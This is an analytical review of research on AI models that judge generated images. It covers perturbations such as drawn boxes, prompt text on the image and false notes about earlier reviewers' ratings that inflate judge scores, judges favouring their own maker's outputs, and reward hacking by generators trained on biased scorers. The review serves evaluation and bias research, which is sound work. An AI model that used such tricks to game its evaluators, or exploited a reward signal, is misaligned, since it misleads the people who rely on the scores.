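*Fooling the LVLM Judges* tested whether small changes to an image raise a judge's score. The researchers generated 500 images with DALL-E 3, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. They made many of the images from altered prompts, so that an image might show four flamingos when the original prompt asked for three. Nine judges scored each image from 0 to 5 against the original prompt, before and after eight kinds of change.

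The table gives the average change in score for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, calculated from the results for each category. Keywords and boxes do not apply to the outdoor scenes, and the beauty filter applies only to people.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn around the main objects | +0.52 | +0.17 |
| The whole prompt written on the image | +0.25 | +0.10 |
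| Gamma correction (lighter or darker midtones) | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| One keyword from the prompt | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Brightness | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Black border | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| The words "Reference Image" | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Beauty filter | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The paper concludes that all the judges are vulnerable and gives most results as percentages, which make the effects look larger. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for animals by 78%, but that was an increase from 0.67 to 1.19, only about a tenth of the scale. The same increase from a starting score of 3 would be 17%.

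The paper also counts any rise in a category's average as a success, however small. By this measure, the changes succeeded in 68% of cases for GPT-4o (23 of 34) and 65% for GPT-4o-mini (22 of 34). If the changes had no effect, random variation would still produce a rise about half the time.

Even 50% is too low a baseline, because the researchers tried several versions of most changes and reported the one that raised the score most. They tried five positions for added text, seven border widths and 16 levels of brightness. If the text had no effect, the average scores for the original images and the five positions would differ only by chance. The original would have the highest of the six averages one time in six, so the researchers would record a success 83% of the time. The success rates are therefore not evidence of bias. When the added text was "Reference Image", GPT-4o's average score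 fell in all five categories, even with the text in the most favourable position.

The boxes are better evidence because the researchers drew them by hand and did not search for the best version. If the effect on individual images had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error over 400 images would be about 0.1 points. GPT-4o's increase of 0.52 is well above that, but most of the smaller changes in the table are not.

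A higher score is not necessarily less accurate. Human scores for indoor scenes average 1.85 when rescaled to run from 0 to 5. Adding boxes raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05, which is closer to the human average, perhaps by helping the model detect objects it had missed. The paper does not report whether the changes made the judges agree less with people. Judges were also instructed to consider both quality and relevance, so a judge could reasonably give a better-lit picture a higher score.

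The beauty filter results provide no clear evidence of aesthetic bias. The filter raised the average score from five judges and lowered it from four. The largest change was a fall of 0.15 points, from the open model LLaVA-OneVision. The paper emphasises that most open judges preferred the filtered faces, but this was only three of the four, and their average scores each rose by less than 0.1 points. The filter is also a tool for restoring damaged faces, so it may have corrected real defects.

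The researchers tested warnings and step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4.1-mini. Under the standard instruction, the seven changes other than the beauty filter raised its scores by about 5% on average. A general warning to "disregard any superficial or stylistic perturbations" made no difference, and neither did reasoning before scoring. A warning that named and defined the particular change reduced the average rise to below 1%, but a developer rarely knows how someone has altered an image.

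These results also suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's sensitivity is real. The researchers chose the versions of each change under the standard instruction and reused them with the other instructions. If the rise in scores had come from a lucky choice of versions, it should have shrunk when the instruction changed, but it still averaged about 5% under the general warning and step-by-step reasoning. The effect is small, since 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's average score is only about 0.07 points.

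Changes this small can still affect close comparisons. When GPT-4.1-mini compared two images of people made from the same prompt, writing the prompt on one of them raised that image's share of wins from 19.5% to 27.0%. For animals, the share rose from 10.5% to 13.5%.

### A more controlled test

Huang and colleagues measured similar effects on 1,196 edited images. They compared each effect with how much a judge's scores varied when they repeated the question or re-saved the image with almost no visible change. People and AI models also checked samples to see whether the added elements had damaged the edit, and these checks raised doubts about only one element, a magnified inset.

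Most added elements lowered the scores. A strip containing one word from the instruction reduced the five judges' instruction-following ratings by 0.17 to 0.67 points on a 1-to-10 scale. A small sticker placed away from the edit reduced them by 0.63 to 1.04 points. The sticker has no bearing on whether the editor followed the instruction, though a judge may reasonably deduct marks for it when rating visual quality.

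The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Huang and colleagues also tested a caption that repeats the editing instruction. It raised GPT-4o's rating for following the instruction by 0.39 points, which is similar to the increase in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* after adjusting for the different scales. The caption had no effect on GPT-5.5 and raised the other three judges' scores by at most 0.19 points. GPT-4o seems to treat a written instruction partly as evidence that the image follows it, and newer judges seem to do so less or not at all.

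False claims about other people's opinions affected every judge. A note that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly raised instruction-following scores by 0.24 to 0.45 points. In pairwise comparisons, the judges chose an image more often when a note claimed that 90% of human evaluators preferred it. Developers can avoid this by leaving earlier ratings and votes out of the judge's prompt.

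Neither study tested ImageReward, PickScore, HPS or VQAScore. The closest evidence comes from *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested CLIPScore and four other measures of how well a caption fits an image. Flipping or slightly rotating the image, or rephrasing the caption, changed scores by about 6% to 9% on average. When two systems differed by only 0.7%, these changes reversed their order in up to 37% of cases. PickScore and HPSv2 also compare CLIP embeddings, so they may be similarly sensitive, but training on people's preferences could have made them more or less sensitive.

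### Whether judges favour their own maker's images

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team make both judges and image generators. If GPT-5 favoured images from GPT-Image, a leaderboard that used GPT-5 as the judge would be unfair to other companies' generators. The main evidence on this kind of favouritism concerns captions.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions. A model might give its own captions high scores because they are better, so the researchers compared its scores with those the other models gave the same captions, after adjusting for how generous each model was overall. A positive result means that a model rates its own captions higher than the others do.

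The bias was positive for all 12 models, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. Without human captions for reference, it was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. These figures are in standard deviations, so a large one can reflect a small difference in marks if the other models agree closely. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors. A weighted panel of five models reduced the bias to 0.15 and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone.

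*EduIllustrate* (2026) found a similar pattern in explanations that combine text and pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored its own explanations at 88.8%, while GPT-5 scored them at 79.6%. GPT-5 scored its own at 81.8%, about 20 points higher than Gemini did, and ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked it last. One judge being more generous overall cannot explain this, because each judge scored its own work higher than the other judge did. The test does not separate the effect of the text from that of the pictures.

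The usual explanation for self-preference applies less well to images. A language model writes text to which it assigns high probability, and Koyama and colleagues cite evidence that judges give probable text higher scores. A judge that only reads images does not calculate how probable a picture is, though the explanation could still apply to a model that both generates and judges images. Self-preference could also arise if a company's judge and generator share training data, or if the company used the judge's ratings to train the generator.

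Telling judges the generator's name seems to have little effect on their ratings. When Huang and colleagues told the judges which model had made an edit, the average rating for editing quality changed by no more than 0.18 points. But they did not test whether judges favour models from their own developer, and a judge could prefer a familiar style without knowing its source.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 contains human choices between images from OpenAI, Google and other developers. Researchers could use these to test directly whether GPT-5 chooses GPT-Image-1's images more often than people do, and whether Gemini 3 Pro does the same with Google's images.

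## What happens when the ratings train or rank image generators

A small bias rarely changes which finished image a rater prefers. It matters more when an algorithm searches for higher-scoring images over thousands of steps, because exploiting the bias is often the easiest way to raise the score.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses ratings only to label preference pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, the study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, the generator makes 16 candidates for each prompt and a scorer rates them. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the winner of a pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Training then compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself. If d is how much better than the copy the generator has become at removing noise from an image, the loss is

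loss = −log σ(β(d_winner − d_loser))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with d in place of a score. The loss falls as the generator improves more on the winner than on the loser. A larger β keeps the generator closer to the copy.

Reinforcement learning uses the ratings as rewards while the generator trains. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes several images for one prompt, often eight, and gives each an advantage:

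A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R is the image's score. The algorithm makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

With a scorer, researchers can also calculate directly which small changes to the generator or its starting noise would raise the score. They cannot do this with a commercial judge that returns only text.

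### Why a small bias grows

Suppose a generator makes vivid and muted pictures equally often and equally well, but a scorer gives vivid ones 0.1 points more. If the generator is trained to maximise its score R minus β times its distance from the original generator, then in theory training multiplies each image's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Vivid pictures rise from 50% of the output to 73% when β is 0.1, and to 99% when β is 0.02. Random scoring errors do much less harm because they do not consistently favour any kind of picture.

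GRPO can enlarge the effect. If four vivid pictures score 0.30 and four muted ones 0.29, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the muted ones had scored 0.20. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. Images for the same prompt often have very similar scores, so a tiny bias can determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

Training an image generator on these ratings can lead to reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score by exploiting flaws in the rater instead of making better images.

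### MJ-Bench's fine-tuning test

In an early comparison of raters as sources of training labels, *MJ-Bench* (2024) used DPO to train six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a different rater's feedback. People then ranked the copies' images for 100 prompts in each category. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better. The last column concerns demographic bias.

| Rater that supplied the feedback | Prompt faithfulness | Safety | Bias |
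|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

HPSv2.1 came first on faithfulness, but when all six copies of the generator started from the same noise, Gemini Ultra (2.15) and GPT-4o (2.16) ranked slightly ahead of it (2.21). Ranking six images without ties gives an average rank of 3.5. The faithfulness column averages 2.6, so people must often have given several images the same rank. HPSv2.1 came last on safety, which is consistent with its poor accuracy on the benchmark's safety pairs. The original generator was not among the six, so the test cannot show whether any of the feedback improved it.

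The training method also affected rank in a smaller comparison. The copy trained on Claude's feedback had an average rank of 3.00 with DPO but 5.17 with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. The copies trained on GPT-4o's feedback had similar ranks with both methods (2.20 and 2.28).

### Brighter, smoother and happier pictures

Training on a scorer can make a generator worse at following requests that conflict with the scorer's biases. Guo and colleagues gave image generators the same prompts for deliberately unpolished pictures that they had used to test scorers. They had HPSv3 score the resulting pictures against the original, plain captions. Because HPSv3 strongly prefers polish, a lower score here means that the generator did more of what the prompt asked. The scores in the last column come from a separate model that rates the specific qualities each prompt asked the generator to spoil.

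| Generator | Extra training reward | HPSv3 score | Quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 9.07 | 8.94 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 12.78 | 10.47 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 6.54 | 8.33 |
| Same, GenEval version | GenEval, a test of prompt-following | 6.55 | 8.11 |
| Same, PickScore version | PickScore | 10.68 | 9.11 |

Both generators trained on scorer ratings made more polished pictures than their base models. The version trained on GenEval did not, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change.

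A language model also judged whether each unpolished picture fitted its prompt better than the picture made from the plain caption. DanceFlux's unpolished pictures failed this test about 64% of the time, a significantly worse result than FLUX.1-dev's. The PickScore version was not significantly worse than its base model (p = 0.57). Its pictures still seem to have changed in the requested direction, but not as much as the base model's.

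To test emotions, Guo and colleagues inserted each emotion into 30 neutral prompts and had BLIP score how clearly each face showed it. Training FLUX on HPSv2.1 and CLIP lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger, from 0.50 to 0.33 for fear and from 0.48 to 0.36 for sadness, but raised it from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness. They left out Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium because it sometimes produced malformed faces, so the test did not measure PickScore's effect on emotions.

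Training on preferences need not have this effect. FLUX Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own taste and tried to avoid a typical AI look, followed the unpolished prompts better than FLUX.1-dev. But it started from a less processed version of the model, which may be the main reason.

The opposite style preferences of HPSv2 and PickScore carry over to the generators trained on them. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, the inpainting model BrushNet already made vibrant pictures, and training on HPSv2 made them too bright, cluttered and vivid. PickScore therefore suited BrushNet better, raising GPT-4's average rating from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. The other model, FLUX.1 Fill, makes plainer pictures, and HPSv2 improved its rating slightly more than PickScore did. A scorer's bias can therefore correct a generator's opposite bias, at least for a while.

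With more candidates or training examples, HPSv2-trained models kept improving according to several scorers, but the ratings GPT-4 gave them fell late in training. Choosing the best and worst of 16 candidates may contribute to this decline by amplifying small biases in the scorer. For example, if vividness correlates with the score at only 0.2 and both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring image will be about 0.7 standard deviations more vivid than the bottom-scoring one on average, compared with about 0.2 when there are only two candidates. Labels based on the average ranking of all nine scorers gave more stable results, probably because some of the biases cancelled out.

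*Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) found similar patterns with reinforcement learning. Training with HPSv2.1 produced abnormal lighting and exaggerated highlights, while training with PickScore produced darker tones and blurry boundaries. Images from the paper's own training method got slightly lower reward scores, but people preferred them to the higher-scoring images in about 68% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

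In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small generator Janus-Pro-1B separately on four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a judge fine-tuned to check prompt faithfulness, and a mix of HPS and the detector. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or the judge produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets.

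The raters often failed to penalise such faults. In 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty image and one without faults, HPS scored the image without faults higher in 53% of pairs and ImageReward did so in about two-thirds. The fine-tuned judge gave both images equal scores in 149 of the pairs. HPSv2.1 did far better on the artificial defects in *MJ-Bench*.

Training on flawed rewards still brought gains. On WISE, a test whose overall score combines prompt consistency, realism and aesthetics, training with HPS as the reward raised Janus-Pro's score from 0.28 to 0.36. Adding a reward for images without structural faults raised it to 0.38, improving realism but lowering the aesthetic score.

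### Attractiveness, race and sexualisation

Mannering and colleagues found that training a generator with a scorer also changes the faces it produces. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore, and made 5,000 images after each of three passes through the training data. Over the course of training, the faces became more attractive, as estimated by a model trained on human labels. They also became noticeably younger and more often female.

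A further test used HPSv2.1 to adjust the starting noise for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", leaving the generators themselves unchanged. After 20 steps, average attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α had followed the prompt well before the adjustment, so its HPSv2.1 scores rose because its images lost the unattractiveness the user had requested. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between attractiveness and scores, because it shows how images change when the scores are used to guide generation.

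Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same method to study sexualisation and race. To test for sexualisation, they used prompts that described ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a phone. When they adjusted the noise to raise PickScore, the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web app, which may partly explain these results.

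To test for changes in race, the researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then adjusted the noise to raise each scorer's rating. Of the images that had shown non-White people, 89.2% showed people classified as White after this adjustment with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with ordinary CLIP. CLIP made these classifications, which reflect only apparent race.

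Some of this change could be the generators returning to what they usually draw, since noise that produces a non-White doctor may be rare. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the scorers caused much of the shift. The scores also support this explanation. On sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people higher than Black people for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones, so a scorer can have this kind of bias without being trained on preference data.

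### Distorted leaderboards

Leaderboards such as LMArena show people images from two generators and turn their choices into Elo ratings. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard, with AI-generated faces on one side and real photographs on the other, using the rankings from their study of 47 participants. From each set of four faces, they matched the less attractive photograph with the more attractive generated face, as rated by the participants. The average attractiveness ratings were 34.1 for the photographs and 67.9 for the generated faces.

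Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished with an average rating of 1,562 and the photographs with 1,438. A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons:

1/(1 + 10^(−124/400)) ≈ 0.67

When the researchers instead matched the more attractive photographs with the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons. But the attractiveness gap was also smaller, at about 10 points compared with 34, so the two leads are not directly comparable.

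The simulation shows that attractiveness can outweigh the advantage of being a real photograph, but not that any current leaderboard is wrong by 124 points. The researchers deliberately chose faces that differed greatly in attractiveness, and most prompts on a general leaderboard do not ask for portraits. The reported 0.6-point margin of error covers only the random order of the simulated matches, not the uncertainty from having 47 participants.

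Automatic rankings have the same weakness. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 all scored the attractive portrait higher than the other in Mannering and colleagues' generated pair, even though the attractive one came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022) and the other from GPT-Image-2 (released in 2026).

Some developers deliberately reward attractiveness. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes training Alibaba's image generator with separate rewards for prompt faithfulness, aesthetics and portraits. The portrait reward explicitly covers facial attractiveness. The full training raised the generator's arena rating by 78 points, equivalent to winning about 61% of comparisons with its earlier version. The gain is evidence that people like the results, but if voters favour attractive faces, some of it may come from making people prettier rather than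 improving the pictures in other ways.

### Training on pairwise verdicts

Wang and colleagues propose replacing scores with comparisons. The generator makes eight images for a prompt, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They trained FLUX.1-dev this way with UnifiedReward-Think, a preference-trained judge that reasons before it answers, and trained other copies on scores. The table gives results on two tests of prompt faithfulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the images for UniGenBench.

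| Training reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 50.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think win rates | 69.5 | 51.9 |

Training the generator on HPSv2 scores made it follow prompts less well than before, while training it on win rates gave the largest improvement. The copy trained on win rates also scored highest on PickScore and ImageReward, which none of the copies had trained on, and its images avoided the oversaturated colours that came with HPSv2.

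Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to win rates being spread more widely than scores. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation, as it does scores. If a judge ranks eight images without ties, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.5. The best of eight equally spaced scores gets the same advantage, whether the gaps are 0.001 or 1. A judge that always chose the darker of two similar images would therefore still push the generator towards darker images. Win rates do limit the influence of one extreme score, which could otherwise give an image an advantage of up to 2.6. Part of the improvement may also come from using a better rater.

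*ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared single-image scores with pairwise rewards for generating unusual driving scenes, keeping the rest of the training the same. The single-image scores brought limited improvement and sometimes led to visual faults, while pairwise rewards produced more convincing vehicles. The comparison covered only five kinds of scene.

The Qwen team's finding seems to show the opposite, but it concerns how people label the data. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on people's ratings of single images and another on their choices between pairs. Both models then scored images one at a time, and the one trained on ratings led to better-looking images. The label format may not be the cause, however, because the annotators had different instructions. Those comparing pairs gave priority to how well the images matched the prompt, while those rating single images judged only quality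 and realism.

*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* compares training with a judge's win rates as the reward to training with HPSv3's scores. It trains a language model to rewrite the prompt at different stages of generation and leaves the image generator unchanged. The table shows how often, according to each rater, the resulting images beat those made with the default settings on 240 real user requests.

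| Generator | Reward in training | Win rate by Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Win rate by HPSv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 60.1 | 52.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | HPSv3 | 37.7 | 65.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 12.5 | 67.5 |

Training on HPSv3 raised win rates as measured by HPSv3 but made the images much worse according to Gemini. The paper describes the results as attractive pictures that ignored small but important details in the prompt. Training on Gemini caused no such loss on HPSv3. The difference could come from Gemini's better reading of prompts as much as from the pairwise format. The experiment also shows that reward hacking can occur without any change to the generator.

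Pairwise judging takes many more judgments than scoring images individually. Scoring eight images takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. For 16 images, the numbers are 16 and 240. *Think Before You Score* therefore uses pairwise labels to train its rater but single-image scores to train the generator, which keeps the number of judgments manageable for larger groups of images. Pairwise rewards also reintroduce position bias, which the Gemini experiment handled by counting a pair as a tie if the two orders gave different winners.

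### Whether generators exploit judges too

Researchers have observed reward hacking when image generators are trained on scores from multimodal models. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on UnifiedReward's scores, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. In Hong and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned judge's scores also rose steadily as other measures of image quality fell. Both raters were trained specifically for the task, so the results may not apply equally to general-purpose judges such as Gemini.

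There is less evidence on pairwise judges. Guo and colleagues included Wang and colleagues' win-rate version of FLUX in their test of unpolished pictures. Its pictures averaged 10.21 on HPSv3, compared with 9.07 for the original FLUX and 12.78 for DanceFlux, which suggests a modest shift towards polish. On emotions, the win-rate version did about as well as the original on anger and sadness, and better on fear.

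Human choices provide a partial check on Gemini 3 Flash's ratings. Thirteen people compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 images made from prompts rewritten by the Gemini-trained model with images made using the default settings or an earlier prompt-rewriting method. Across four comparisons, they preferred the Gemini-trained model's results 54% to 59% of the time, while Gemini preferred them 60% to 66% of the time. The gap could mean that training had begun to exploit Gemini's particular preferences. It could also come from inconsistent human choices, which pull win rates towards 50%. With 511 choices across the four comparisons, each human figure also has a margin of error of roughly nine points. Tracking human and Gemini win rates together during training would show directly whether the human rate starts to fall while Gemini's is still rising.

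## Judging by written criteria and checklists

A single score or verdict does not show which part of an image is wrong. One remedy is to replace it with separate questions, such as whether the image contains a cat and whether the cat is red. People can then check each answer.

### Questions that depend on other questions

Two methods from 2023 established this approach. In TIFA, by Yushi Hu and colleagues, a language model turns the prompt into questions and another model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, by Cho and colleagues, also records which questions depend on others. Ban and colleagues use the same principle in Arena-T2I Hard and illustrate it with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair":

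1. Is there a cat in the image?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair in the image?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

Suppose the generator draws a red dog on a blue chair. The answer to question 1 is "no", so questions 2 and 5 no longer make sense. But a judge may still answer "yes" to both because the image shows a red animal on a chair, which gives the image a score of 4/5 = 0.8. Under the dependency rule, a "no" to question 1 also counts as a "no" to questions 2 and 5, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

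The rule also magnifies mistakes on the early questions. Ban and colleagues show Gemini-3-Flash's answers to 33 questions about a picture of the Hindu god Vishnu. When it answered the questions one at a time, it found the requested peepal tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it. When it answered them all in one reply, it marked the tree as absent, and the image lost all three points.

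### Arena-T2I Hard

Arena-T2I Hard applies this method to 310 long prompts from real users, with about 31 questions per prompt. The best of 11 commercial generators, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, satisfied 85.5% of the requirements, and the worst satisfied 52.3%. On the older Davidsonian Scene Graph prompts, the same generators all scored between 84% and 95%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

The overall ranking of generators hardly depends on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every generator's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but none moved more than one place. The two sets of questions produced less similar rankings on individual prompts (average Spearman correlation 0.68).

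To test the judges, a person labelled 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with 93.0% of the labels and Qwen3.5-27B with 91.9%. These figures overstate how reliable the judges are, because about 70% of the correct answers were "yes". When a requirement was not met, the two models detected this only 81% to 85% of the time, and the older Qwen3-VL-32B only 49% of the time.

Missed faults make good and bad images look more alike. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly accepted 99% of met requirements and wrongly accepted 51% of unmet ones. If an image meets a share t of its requirements, its expected score is therefore

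0.99t + 0.51(1 − t)

An image that meets half its requirements would score 0.75 and one that meets 80% would score 0.89, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 14.

Ban and colleagues also used the checklist as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Because the checklist measures only faithfulness, they combined it with PickScore. Adding the two rewards directly would let the one with the larger spread dominate, so they calculated a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and added the advantages.

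Training on HPSv3 alone lowered the generator's Arena-T2I Hard score from 32.8% to 28.1%, while training on the combined reward raised it to 40.5%. This test favours the combined reward because both use the same kind of checklist. In human votes, which are more independent, people preferred the combined version to the HPSv3 version 63.0% of the time, to a version trained on PickScore alone 56.2% of the time, and to the original generator 55.9% of the time. With roughly 300 votes per comparison, the last two leads are barely larger than the margin of error.

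The dependency rule seems to help in training too. When Ban and colleagues kept the same questions but ignored the dependencies, Gemini-3-Flash preferred the resulting images to those from the full method only 45.8% of the time. A fixed list of 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects are present, gave a similar result (46.6%).

### Auto-Rubric as Reward

Questions drawn from a prompt can show whether an image is faithful to it, but not which of two faithful images people will prefer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* instead derives general criteria from human choices, without changing the judge's parameters. The method has four steps:

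1. A multimodal model receives a prompt, two images and a label showing which one people preferred. It writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice. As few as 100 labelled pairs are enough.
2. In a separate step, a model applies each rubric to the same pair. If the rubric does not lead to the labelled winner, the model revises it up to five times and then discards it. About 87% of rubrics pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% end up discarded.
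3. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one, grouped by theme.
4. The judge receives the merged rubric with each new prompt and pair of images, and chooses the better image.

The second step is a weak check because it tests a rubric on the same pair it was written to explain. A rubric could pass and still be useless for other images. In the last step, the judge gives one overall verdict instead of answering each criterion separately, so the rubric works more like a detailed instruction than a checklist.

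On the text-to-image pairs of RewardBench 2, the rubric raised GPT-5's accuracy from 70.5% to 74.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 75.1% to 78.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 57.6% to 62.7%. The gains on HPDv3, the data set used to train HPSv3, were 1.7 to 3.7 points. All three judges also improved on two image-editing tests, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

The rubric reduced position bias less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. On HPDv3 without the rubric, GPT-5 was right 88.7% of the time with the images in their original order and 56.1% with the order reversed, a gap of 32.6 points. The rubric narrowed the gap to 28.2 points, so reversing the order still changed the verdict on at least 28% of pairs.

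Also giving the judge examples of human choices, with reasons, narrowed GPT-5's gap to 9.3 points and raised its average accuracy over both orders to 88.8%. The examples came from the training portion of the same data set, which gives an in-domain advantage. This advantage cannot fully explain the result, since HPSv3 was trained on far more of this data and reached only 76.9%.

The paper also used the judges' verdicts to train FLUX.1-dev. The generator made two images per prompt. The image the judge chose received a reward of 1, and the other received a penalty of 0.1. The table shows the results on three tests of prompt faithfulness.

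| Reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | UniGenBench++, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 0.66 | 83.84 | 60.97 |
| GPT-5 without the rubric | 0.76 | 84.97 | 64.22 |
| GPT-5 with the rubric | 0.78 | 85.41 | 65.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the rubric | 0.77 | 85.02 | 64.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rubric | 0.80 | 85.76 | 65.89 |

Most of the improvement came from using a strong judge, since Gemini without the rubric produced 61% to 79% of the gain it produced with the rubric. Position bias probably does less harm here than on a leaderboard because both images come from the same generator. If their order is random, the resulting errors do not favour any particular kind of picture.

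### Weighted rules and trained judges

Kao and colleagues turn written criteria into a numerical score in AutoRubric-T2I. They start from 256 preference pairs and have Gemini-3-Flash propose rules that explain people's choices. For each rule and image, a judge gives the probability that the image satisfies the rule, much as VQAScore does for the whole prompt. The final score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀

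where pⱼ is the probability of "yes" for rule j and wⱼ is the rule's weight. A fitting procedure chooses the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty on their total size that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. Gemini then studies pairs that the current rules get wrong and proposes new rules. After up to ten rounds, the method keeps the 20 most useful rules, all with positive weights, so that satisfying a rule never lowers an image's score.

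The method needs slightly more data than the 256 pairs. A separate preference scorer helps select those pairs from a much larger collection, and the researchers use further labelled pairs to decide which round's rules to keep.

RubricRM, by Kan and colleagues, trains a judge to write its own rubric for each prompt. For each of the 31,835 preference pairs in the training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the human label and wrote a rubric, weights and scores consistent with it. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to produce the same kind of evaluation without seeing the label. Reinforcement learning then brought its score differences on each criterion closer to Gemini's.

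In one example, the prompt asks for a flooded cranberry bog with geese flying in a V. RubricRM gives prompt adherence and realism weights of 30% each, and composition and logical consistency 20% each. One image gets full marks, 4 on every criterion. The other has distorted geese, no clear V, and odd stripes of berries and water. It gets 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of

0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1

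The table compares the methods on RewardBench 2's text-to-image pairs. In the unaided condition, each model compares two images directly.

| Method | What it learns | Labelled pairs | Model | Unaided (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | one general rubric | about 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | one general rubric | about 100 | GPT-5 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
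| RubricRM | how to write and apply rubrics | 31,835 | Qwen3.5-9B | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 20 weighted rules | 256 | Gemini-3-Flash | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 20 weighted rules | 256 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 62.5 |

All five results are above HPSv3's of about 60%. Arena-T2I Hard's checklist is not in the table because it is not learned from preferences and measures only faithfulness.

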